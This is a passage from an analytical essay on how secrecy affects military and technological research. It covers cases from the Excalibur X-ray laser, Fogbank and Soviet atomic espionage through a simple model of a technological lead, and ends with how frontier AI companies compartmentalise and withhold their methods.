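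Classification also restricted cautious scientists more than enthusiastic ones. Wood, who did not work on the free-electron laser, another Livermore device, claimed in a letter to the Wall Street Journal that it had recently produced more than 1,000 megawatts. Several people who knew the program told the Los Angeles Times that the figures were much too high, but that classification rules kept them from giving the right ones. In June 1985 Andrew Sessler, a physicist on the project, complained to Batzel that his group could not publish or discuss its results, and asked whether it now could. Teller also gave a reporter at the San Jose airport good news in April 1985 about a secret X-ray laser test held two weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*.

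This is the strongest evidence in the Excalibur case that secrecy prolonged errors. When a newspaper prints a false number, someone who knows the right one normally replies. Here, the people who knew it could lose their clearances, and therefore their jobs, for replying. Teller, who was famous and had friends in the White House, could take more risks. He had argued in 1973 that the United States should give up all scientific secrecy. If it had, his colleagues could have answered his claims in public.

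But secrecy did not produce the exaggeration. Teller and Wood believed in the weapon and wanted money for it, and Teller's position at Livermore protected them. "You cross Teller at your peril here," one veteran scientist told the Los Angeles Times (*Arms Cut Spells 'Turning Point' for Livermore Lab*). Batzel's reasons for discouraging Woodruff's letters were not about classification either. Keyworth, Nitze and McFarlane could all receive secret information, so a secret letter from Woodruff would have reached them as easily as Teller's did. Some officials who heard from Teller and Wood later told an Energy Department investigator that they had not felt misled.

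The correction was also slow because testing Excalibur took a nuclear explosion. In July 1972, John Kepros and colleagues at the University of Utah reported an X-ray laser made from copper sulfate and unflavored gelatin. Anyone with a suitable laser could check the result, and Hecht recounts that other laboratories tried, could not reproduce it, and soon lost interest. Only a weapons laboratory could have repeated the Excalibur experiment, even without secrecy. But without secrecy, outside physicists could have examined the design of the instrument, which is where the error was.

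Funding continued after Livermore had corrected its figures. In fiscal 1986 the Pentagon was giving the laboratory an extra $20 million for the X-ray laser program, and it proposed transferring another $62 million, most of it for Livermore, according to GAO. Officials argued that the United States had to learn what a Soviet X-ray laser could do. That was a legitimate reason to continue the research even if the weapon looked doubtful, and it was hard to refute because the Soviet program was also secret. Underground tests of bomb-driven X-ray lasers continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

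### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by the Navy's submarine-launched Trident missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. About two decades later, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76s. Engineers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee tried several times over several years but could not duplicate it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

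In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained why the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had trouble making Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to the GAO report quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed, Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*. NNSA had foreseen trouble and planned to reduce the risk, but did not carry out the plan effectively. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. NNSA spent $69 million on the Fogbank problems, and the delay caused logistical difficulties for the Navy, according to GAO.

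An agency spokesman denied that the agency had lost crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group that favors nuclear arms reductions, also rejected the idea that the country had run out of expertise, and blamed bad management for the problems in the auditors' report. This explanation has some merit. The Arms Control Association lists an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight as the reasons the warhead was late, and all of these could have happened without any loss of knowledge. But a better schedule would only have given the engineers more time to rediscover the process, which they would still have had to do.

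Secrecy probably contributed less to the loss of knowledge about making Fogbank than the material's name suggests. Secret programs can keep excellent records, and the Soviet ones kept far too many. Declassification would not have produced a second manufacturer, since the material had one customer and, as far as outsiders know, one use. Publication could have left a description in libraries, but that may not have been enough. Los Alamos later reported that the original ingredients contained an impurity that the finished material needed, and that the modern plant's better cleaning process removed it. The first makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded the need for it.

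Publication might have helped in a less direct way. If university chemists had studied Fogbank in the 1980s, one of them might have found out what the impurity did, though it's equally possible that nobody would have bothered with a material that had no civilian use. The more certain cause of the lost knowledge was that the government went so long without making Fogbank. Open industries also lose processes this way when the last factory closes.

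### What cleared reviewers caught

Defenders of classification reply that secret work is reviewed. An agency can clear a few excellent scientists from outside the project, show them everything, and get most of the benefit of open criticism without informing a rival. Excalibur strongly supports this argument. Scientists at Los Alamos and members of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances who advise the government, identified problems with the work and helped find a subtle error in an experiment that hardly anyone else in the world could have run. According to the Energy Department, Livermore had requested most of the scientific reviews itself. Afterward it changed some of its instruments, and the Goldstone test, which used a new kind of reflector, showed that the beam was weaker than advertised.

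Critics of secret programs seem to have been most useful when they worked for a competitor and could take their own measurements. Los Alamos met both conditions. The Bureau of Ordnance had no such competitor in the 1920s and 1930s, and the submariners who eventually took that role got their evidence by fighting a war.

Reviewers can also be limited to the question officials ask them. GAO noted that the Excalibur critics were program participants or peer reviewers, not independent outsiders, and that most supported the program. They were asking how to improve the laser, not whether the country should want one. A White House panel that included Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on lasers, had considered that second question in 1982 and concluded that Excalibur could not yet be regarded as a military technology. Reagan still announced his missile defense program the next year.

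The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, ran a more open study of lasers and particle beams as missile defenses, using a panel with access to classified material. The panel's report, published in 1987, concluded that even in the best circumstances, an informed decision about such weapons would require a decade or more of intensive research. The panel took about eighteen months to write the report, and removing the secrets took about seven more.

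Wood and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos replied that the report contained errors of up to a factor of 100, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*. Frederick Seitz, who had chaired the 1970 task force on secrecy, called it the most seriously flawed document he had seen the society's council issue in 55 years. The panel may have made mistakes, but its critics could point to specific numbers that other physicists could check. In the Excalibur dispute, by contrast, Woodruff told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the public would never know what information he and Teller had disagreed about.

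Review by people with security clearances is least useful when those who need the findings lack clearance or get them too late. Representatives Edward Markey and Bill Green asked GAO to look into the X-ray laser's measurements, but they did not get its classified briefing until April 10, 1986, more than three months after the Goldstone test.

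## Whether secrecy slows followers more than it slows the leader

Secrecy that slows a country's own work can still benefit that country if it slows rivals more. Most of the evidence on how much secrecy slowed rivals concerns nuclear weapons, because historians can now read German and Soviet records of what their scientists knew and when. This evidence is more limited than the evidence of harm at home, and the most famous case has recently become much weaker.

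### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce in 1940. That April, Fermi and Herbert Anderson of Columbia University measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure, which meant graphite might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request.

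In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on heavy water from then on and never got enough of it. Weart wrote in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked both sides' measurements with modern data and reached a different conclusion. Physicists express absorption in millibarns, and lower is better. The true value for pure carbon in these experiments is about 3.2. Fermi measured commercial graphite, whose impurities should have given a figure above 5, but errors in his method gave him 3.0, close to the value for pure carbon. Americans who repeated the measurement in 1942 got 4.9.

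Bothe measured a neutron absorption of 9.2 for the best German graphite. To correct for impurities, he burned the graphite, measured the ash, and subtracted its share, which left 7.5 for carbon itself. But much of the impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly and escapes when graphite burns. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled by the missing boron. Szilard guessed the reason that month. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle found the boron a few months later.

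If Fermi had published his figure for neutron absorption in graphite, Bothe would have seen that his own was more than twice as high, and that Fermi's matched what Heisenberg had predicted in 1939. He would probably have suspected his graphite sooner. But the German army already knew about the boron contamination when it reviewed the project in February 1942. It rejected graphite because it thought nobody could make a purer kind in practice. German industry had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and steelmakers needed whatever coke there was. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite the highest priority in the war economy. If Fermi's measurement had been published, the Germans would have learned what was wrong some months earlier, but they would still have lacked the coke.

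The German project also suffered from its own secrecy. The army passed reports to scientists on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly what Hanle had found. American secrecy may also have misled Britain, an ally, which Weart lists among the countries that dismissed carbon without seeing the figure.

### Hiding that the work exists

Publication sometimes started a rival's program. In the spring of 1939 Szilard's circle asked a French team under Frédéric Joliot not to publish its work on the neutrons released in fission. Joliot refused, partly because he thought copies would reach Germany anyway. On April 22 the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, enough to make a chain reaction look possible. According to Weart, the paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, which began to support the research, and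 it may have done the same in the Soviet Union. French silence would have delayed those letters, but probably not for long, because the Columbia group had made a similar discovery and other laboratories could have.

A halt in publication can also reveal a secret program. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books's review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. How much the letter mattered is unclear, because Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British government report that a bomb was feasible.

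The Germans had no such report. After the war, British officers secretly recorded captured German physicists. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes them trying to recall any sign of the Allied work, but they remembered little beyond hints from 1940 and a rumor about a threat to bomb Dresden. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it might have decided otherwise had it known the Americans were building one. So hiding the project probably denied Germany more than hiding the carbon figure did, though nobody can test this.

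Announcing a weapons program can help a rival, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended building one, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the nuclear program, did nothing for months. When President Truman announced in early 1950 that the United States would go ahead, Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them that February (Holloway, *David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

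### What spies saved the Soviet Union

Spies took information that the United States was trying to protect, so the time they saved the Soviet Union is a rough measure of the delay that better secrecy would have caused. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, gives the best-known estimate. It concludes that Fuchs, the physicists Bruno Pontecorvo and Allan Nunn May, and the Los Alamos machinist David Greenglass together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years.

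The committee's staff based the 18 months on the reasoning that the Soviets could skip mistakes the Americans had made, not on a calculation, and some of their grounds were weak. They did not know whether Pontecorvo had passed on anything before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, by which time the first Soviet bomb had already exploded. They also did not know of Oscar Seborer, another spy at Los Alamos, whom historians identified in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*.

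American forecasts give a rough check on how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, some physicists predicted in 1946 that the Soviets would need about five years to build an atomic bomb. They took three, so if the forecast was right for a country without spies, spying saved about two years. But other experts guessed dates as late as 1970, and the forecasters may have underrated Soviet physics.

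The spies helped most with the design of the bomb. Plutonium made in a reactor sometimes fissions by itself, so a simple gun-type bomb would blow itself apart too early. Los Alamos discovered this in 1944 and needed about a year to build an implosion bomb instead. Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium to study, learned of the problem from Fuchs, along with a detailed description of the solution, and their first bomb was close to a copy of the American one. Without him they would probably have run into the problem only after their own reactors were making plutonium, which alone could have delayed them by something like a year.

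The spies helped much less with the factories. Fuchs also knew the theory behind gaseous diffusion, which Oak Ridge eventually relied on to separate uranium, and the committee's staff thought his knowledge had spared the Soviets many false leads. Yet according to Holloway, the Soviet Union got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Its first reactor for making plutonium had to close for a year. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. Soviet officers found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the program's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, reportedly said this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That uranium may have saved almost as much time as the spies did.

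Soviet secrecy also reduced the value of what the spies sent. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where his information came from, and many of them believed some other Soviet group had done the work. His colleagues still checked the bomb description for themselves, because it might have been wrong or planted. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov, two veterans of the program, reject the claim that spies rather than physicists built the bomb. They had their own reputations to defend, but Holloway, who had no such stake, also thinks the Soviet physicists could have built it without the spies, though more slowly.

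The most reasonable estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It tested its first bomb 49 months after the United States did, so secrecy that kept the spies out would have lengthened the gap by roughly a quarter to a half.

### Hydrogen bombs

The American hydrogen bomb was at least as secret as the atomic bomb, and this time the spies did not help. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of American ideas from 1946, which were wrong. Soviet officials showed it to one group of theorists, under Yakov Zeldovich, but not to a second group under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov. Tamm's group checked the design that Zeldovich's group had worked out and decided that it would fail. Sakharov then proposed a different one, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953. The stolen information probably wasted some Soviet effort.

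The Americans could not hide how powerful their tests were. In November 1955, just before the Soviet Union tested a bomb with a design much like the American one, Soviet scientists wrote to their leaders that they did not know whether the United States had found the same principle, but judged from the size of the explosions that the Americans probably had.

Britain and China also built hydrogen bombs without the American design. Britain took about five years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first successful hydrogen bomb, and China took two years and eight months. The United States had taken more than seven years, and France took more than eight. If secrecy about the design had been the main obstacle, the later countries should have taken about as long as the United States, or at least about as long as one another. China's speed suggests that money, talent and the knowledge that such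 a bomb was possible mattered more. The comparison doesn't show how much time the design would have saved, which might have been months for China and years for France.

### What a stolen design leaves out

Tacit knowledge gives a leader some protection even without secrecy, because a rival cannot get it from stolen documents. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied its role in nuclear weapons. They wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

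Britain's first atomic bomb shows that knowing how a bomb works is only a small part of being able to make one. About twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in important positions. Britain still needed almost six years from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test, longer than the Soviet crash program or the Manhattan Project took. Britain also spent much less than either, so the case doesn't prove that missing know-how caused the delay.

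In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory tested how much secrecy slows followers by asking three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. They produced a credible design. By then, secrecy about the basic design would have delayed a competent country very little. The remaining obstacles were the materials and the skill to shape them.

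In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are harder to copy than older ones. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, because a good shipbuilding industry could work out most of what it needed. Modern weapons have far more parts that must work together, and engineers learn to combine them through years of testing and failure. Gilli and Gilli argue that this is why China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, especially its engines, even though hackers had stolen a great deal of American data.

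One reply is that a follower can get most of the military value without building an equal copy. China has built more J-20 stealth fighters than the United States built F-22s, and a somewhat worse aircraft in larger numbers may be good enough. A rival can also use stolen data to find a weapon's weaknesses, which takes much less skill than building the weapon. Complexity protects a leader only from countries without the necessary industry, and as a follower's engineers get better, they can use more of what they steal.

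If Gilli and Gilli are right, keeping designs secret slows followers less than officials tend to assume, because followers could not have used much of the information anyway. Secrecy is more useful when it stops them from learning how the work is done, for instance by working beside the people who do it.

### Where the leaks came from

In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences examined how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. Reagan administration officials suspected it was leaking through universities and wanted more control over unclassified research. The Academy's panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, received secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, and six members saw more sensitive material.

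Admiral Bobby Inman, an intelligence official, said that Soviet and East European intelligence services obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organizations supplied most of the rest. Only a small percentage came from scientists and students, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The intelligence agencies could not show the report's panel any case in which information from an American university had damaged national security.

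Much of what the Soviet Union acquired was equipment, including hundreds of machines for making and testing chips. Classifying more research papers would not have stopped that. The panel worried more about long-term visitors who learned a laboratory's methods by taking part in its research, the kind of transfer one would expect from MacKenzie and Spinardi's work.

These figures are rough. The intelligence agencies had begun studying the problem systematically only in late 1981, and nobody said how they had measured a percentage of "technology." The 70 percent also includes what intelligence officers collected openly. The universities' share may be small partly because the most sensitive research was already classified. If so, the figure shows that leaving the remaining research open did little harm, but not that classification was useless.

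The panel also doubted that the Soviet Union made good use of what it collected, and named the compartments separating Soviet scientists as one likely obstacle. In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) reported that the Soviet Union had perhaps 100,000 people sifting and distributing unclassified foreign material, but they were skeptical that this sped up weapons work.

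### A simple model of the lead

A simple model can show when secrecy should widen a lead. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the works discussed above proposes it. One year of progress is what the leader achieves in a year of open work, so the leader's open speed is 1. The follower's open speed is u. Secrecy cuts the leader's speed by a fraction s and the follower's by a fraction d.

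Under openness the lead grows by 1 − u each year. Under secrecy the leader moves at 1 − s and the follower at u(1 − d), so the lead grows by:

(1 − s) − u(1 − d) = (1 − u) + (ud − s)

Secrecy therefore widens the lead only if ud is greater than s. Suppose that u is 0.9 and s is 0.15. If secrecy slows the follower by 10 percent, ud is 0.09, and the leader loses 0.06 years of lead each year compared with openness. If it slows the follower by 30 percent, ud is 0.27, and the leader gains 0.12 years of lead a year. The break-even point is a slowdown of about 17 percent. The table shows the results after five years if the two countries start level.

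| | Leader's progress (years) | Follower's progress (years) | Lead (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Secrecy, d = 0.10 | 4.25 | 4.05 | 0.20 |
| Secrecy, d = 0.30 | 4.25 | 3.15 | 1.10 |

Whether secrecy helps the leader depends heavily on the follower's own speed, u. If u were 0.5, secrecy would have to slow the follower by more than 30 percent to help, because a slow follower has less speed to lose. A leader therefore has the least reason to keep secrets from its slowest rivals.

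Suppose a follower only copies, so it always has what the leader had some time ago. The lag is T0 under openness and T1 under secrecy. The lead is the progress the leader makes during that lag. Measured in months of progress at the open pace, it is T0 under openness and (1 − s) × T1 under secrecy. If secrecy slows the leader by 20 percent (s = 0.2) and the open lag is six months, secrecy must stretch the lag beyond 7.5 months to widen the lead, which is a fairly low bar. If secrecy doubled the lag to twelve months, the lead would grow from 6 months of progress to 9.6.

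### Which cases fit the model

The first Soviet atomic bomb is the closest case to pure copying, at least in its design. The Soviet lag was 49 months. If spies saved 18 months, it would have been about 67 without them. Secrecy that kept the spies out would then have widened the American lead as long as it slowed the Americans by less than about 27 percent. The recorded delays from Groves's rules add up to a few months at most, or under 10 percent of a project that took about three years. The true figure could be higher, since many delays leave no record, but it would have to be almost three times as high to change the result. On these numbers, strict secrecy about the bomb was worth having, and the Americans' mistake was letting Fuchs into the project.

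The Soviet Union's copies of IBM computers also fit the copying version, but secrecy would have slowed the Soviets less in this case. IBM sold its machines all over the world and could not have hidden them without losing the customers who funded the next generation. The Soviet copies lagged mostly because Soviet factories were weak. In such a case, the leader bears the full burden of secrecy while the follower's lag hardly grows.

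The Soviet hydrogen bomb is closer to the first version, in which the follower makes its own discoveries. Secrecy about the American design seems to have slowed Sakharov and his colleagues somewhat, but nobody knows by how much. German reactor research also fits that version. Withholding the carbon figure did little to slow the Americans, since the physicists who needed it already had it, and it probably did little to slow the Germans either.

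The model compares how fast each side builds the same thing, so it leaves out the value of delaying countermeasures. The Soviet military had little interest in building stealth aircraft, so u was close to zero and secrecy could not have widened the lead in stealth. Secrecy was valuable because it delayed radars that could detect the F-117.

Historians and economists know some of these numbers much better than others. The best measure of s is the fall of a quarter to two-fifths in the number of later patents that cite the work behind a secret one. But that applies to a single line of invention, and a country's whole program would slow by less if its other lines stayed open. Historians can estimate u afterward from the dates of tests, but a government deciding what to classify has to guess. Nobody has a good measure of d, even from Gross's wartime data. For copiers, the 1970 task force guessed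 that secrets last one to five years, which is too wide a range to settle much. If a rival needs a year to use a published result, one year of secrecy doubles the lag, and five years multiplies it by six.

The model also treats s and d as constant. This biases it toward secrecy, because d falls toward zero once a secret gets out, while s lasts until somebody declassifies the secret.

### A wider lead with less technology

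In the table, the leader that gains most from secrecy has a lead 0.6 years wider after five years than it would have had in the open, but its own technology is 0.75 years less advanced.

If the follower only copies, secrecy widens the lead once, while the leader's lost progress grows every year. Suppose secrecy doubles a six-month lag and slows the leader by 20 percent. The lead widens by 3.6 months of progress at the open pace, and the leader loses 2.4 months of progress every year. After eighteen months the loss equals the gain. After five years the leader is a full year behind where openness would have put it, and its lead is still only 3.6 months wider. The follower also falls further behind where openness would have put it, since it is copying a slower leader.

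Whether a country's lead over its rivals matters more than its own rate of progress depends on what the technology is for. In 1945 being first to the atomic bomb mattered most, and a country that fears an enemy's bomb can sensibly accept slower progress if the enemy slows down more. A government that wants cheaper electricity or better computers gains little when a rival fails to get them. Most military technology falls between these cases. A fighter, for example, has to beat enemy fighters, but it also needs enough range and an affordable price.

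Corson's panel recommended that the United States protect its lead by continuing to advance quickly, not by security measures that might choke off communication among its own scientists, according to a press report, *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*. The model supports this advice where s is large and followers are slow or already well informed. The model supports secrecy where a small group can do the work without much outside help and a capable rival is missing one important piece, as the Soviet bomb designers were in 1945.

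## Secrecy inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, decide for themselves what to keep secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to build AI that can outperform people, that these companies published most of their important methods until about 2022. By 2024 the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, and he thought almost all frontier progress was happening inside them.

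Each American frontier AI company wants to stay ahead of the other American companies, while the US government wants all of them to stay ahead of China's. When a company hides a method from its American or Chinese competitors, it normally hides it from both, even when the country would be better off if American companies shared it with each other.

### What the companies withhold

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was delaying some papers by six months and requiring several approvals to publish, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The delay applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reprinted part of the story. One DeepMind researcher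 said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017. OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, and Google's investors then worried that the company had given up its early lead.

DeepMind also places legally binding limits on what its employees may say in public. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff in London were increasingly frustrated with the limits.

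OpenAI employees can work only on projects they are cleared for, a practice the company calls "information tenting", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This is much like how special access programs work. When OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. OpenAI also keeps its internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves an internet connection.

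OpenAI had been tightening its security since 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did not comment.

Some employees found the tents almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which adds that OpenAI has since refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting slowed collaboration. These accounts mostly come from one newspaper story with unnamed sources, and none includes an estimate of the time lost.

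Companies also keep each major model to themselves for months of testing and refinement before releasing it, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and did not plan to release it for months. Safety testing is one reason to wait. Another is that competitors could buy a model that speeds up AI research and use it in their own work.

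Keeping a model in-house slows an AI company less than most kinds of secrecy do, because the engineers who build the model are also among its most important users. The F-117, by contrast, stayed hidden from the officers who would have planned a war with it. The AI company mainly gives up sales and what it would have learned from customers.

### Five levels of protection

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, describes in detail what it would take to keep AI methods secret and why they are worth guarding. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, on top of the growth in computing power itself.

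An algorithmic insight is harder to guard than a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few secure servers. An insight may exist in code, documents and the heads of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights are also short. Participants in RAND's study pointed out that the main idea of the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

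RAND's researchers make compartmentalization the central principle of their security plan. They describe five levels, each designed to stop a stronger adversary than the one before.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
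| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Formal compartments, each with its own nondisclosure agreement, and no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | No AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, limits on travel and remote work, and reviews of publications |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | No one works in more than one of the top compartments, no remote work on protected insights, and on-site living quarters |

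Levels 1 and 2 add little to what many companies already do. The constraints become noticeable at level 3, although defense contractors work under similar ones. At levels 4 and 5 they are likely to substantially change how a company works, and some may require the government's help. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need the higher levels to start planning now.

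The ban on outside coding assistants would hurt some companies much more than others. A company that trains its own models could run one inside the locked facility. A smaller developer that rents its assistant from a competitor would have to do without or use a weaker one.

Keeping staff out of each other's compartments could slow research more. Los Alamos could not have held its weekly colloquium under such a rule. RAND's researchers call the rule particularly challenging for AI because people in the field often need to combine insights from several areas. Someone who improves the training data, for example, may need to know how the model's design has changed, and a manager who draws the boundaries in advance can't foresee every such need.

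The experts RAND consulted agreed that protecting insights requires elaborate compartmentalization. They also largely agreed that the strictest measures would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, but they did not agree on whether the protection would be worth it. That depends on how valuable a company's insights are, which RAND leaves each company to judge.

Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, and one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, so few participants knew from experience which conversations a research team can do without. The workshop took place in May 2025, and AI systems have since taken over much more of the research. Although this is the best current plan for locking down an AI company, its summary and conclusions don't estimate how much any level would slow the company's progress, and a company would need that estimate to decide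 whether to use the plan.

### How followers keep up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a significant sacrifice, which gave him some reason to make the gaps sound small.

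Competitors can learn a lot from a product once it is on sale. OpenAI guarded o1 closely until it released the first version in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Soviet physicists had similarly judged from the size of American explosions that the United States had probably found the right principle for a hydrogen bomb. Secrecy inside OpenAI may have protected the idea behind o1 during development, but it could not protect it for long afterward.

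It is harder to say how much DeepSeek owed to distillation and how much to its own engineers. RAND's researchers credit its success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. DeepSeek's methods looked remarkably efficient because it reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek published technical reports on its models, so American companies could study its methods while keeping their own secret.

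One commenter on StanislavKrym's post has the impression that Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. If so, controlling access to released models may slow followers more than hiding research papers does, and it puts no barriers between a company's own researchers.

Employees also take know-how with them when they leave. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to data from Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). A company can forbid departing employees to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed, so its rivals gain tacit knowledge that a published paper would have left out.

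Zeki's researchers noted that DeepMind lost researchers at the same time as it tightened its publication rules, which may have made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish. If so, the rules drove some researchers to rivals, which gained more useful know-how by hiring them than they would have from a paper. But most of those who left did not go somewhere known for openness. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their main methods secret, so pay, computing power and the chance to work on better models probably mattered more.

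### The case for lockdown

Aschenbrenner wants something close to RAND's top security levels, including government clearances, researchers working in secure rooms, and strict limits on what each employee can learn. In 2024 he compared security at the leading AI companies to that of ordinary startups. He wrote that thousands of people could reach the most important secrets and that anyone could learn a good deal at parties in San Francisco. He estimated that stealing the secrets would help China at least as much as having ten times the computing power.

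In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, so a state could presumably have done at least as well.

Aschenbrenner argues that strict security is worth slowing American companies somewhat, because it is better to keep a lead while progressing at 90 percent of full speed than to progress at full speed and have everything stolen. He says no company will accept a 10 percent slowdown alone, since it would lose ground to its American competitors, but the country would be better off if they all accepted it.

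The argument depends on how much would otherwise leak. Aschenbrenner compares the locked-down lead with no lead, but American companies are still 6 to 12 months ahead of China's despite whatever has leaked. Suppose the follower only copies and is nine months behind. By the model in the previous section, secrecy that slows the leader by 10 percent widens the lead if it stretches the lag beyond ten months, which looks achievable. If the lag grew to twelve months, the lead would widen by 1.8 months of progress. But the leader would lose 1.2 months of progress every year, so the loss would equal the gain after eighteen months.

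Aschenbrenner's 10 percent is also an illustration, and nobody has measured the real slowdown. It might well reach 30 percent if staff are barred from each other's work, and then the lag would have to grow from nine months to almost thirteen before the lead widened. Chinese companies also do original work, which secrecy slows much less than it slows copying.

He gives two reasons to think the slowdown could be small. He guesses that only dozens of people at each company need to know the important details of any one breakthrough, so a company could monitor them closely and leave most of its staff alone. He also points to trading firms, which stay ahead of their competitors while keeping secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

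The trading firms are a good example of private companies keeping short, valuable secrets without military guards. But many of them pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months or years, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce such agreements. The guess about dozens of people is weaker. At Los Alamos, nobody would have thought the young soldiers who ran the punch-card machines needed to understand the bomb, but they invented better ways to calculate once they understood it.

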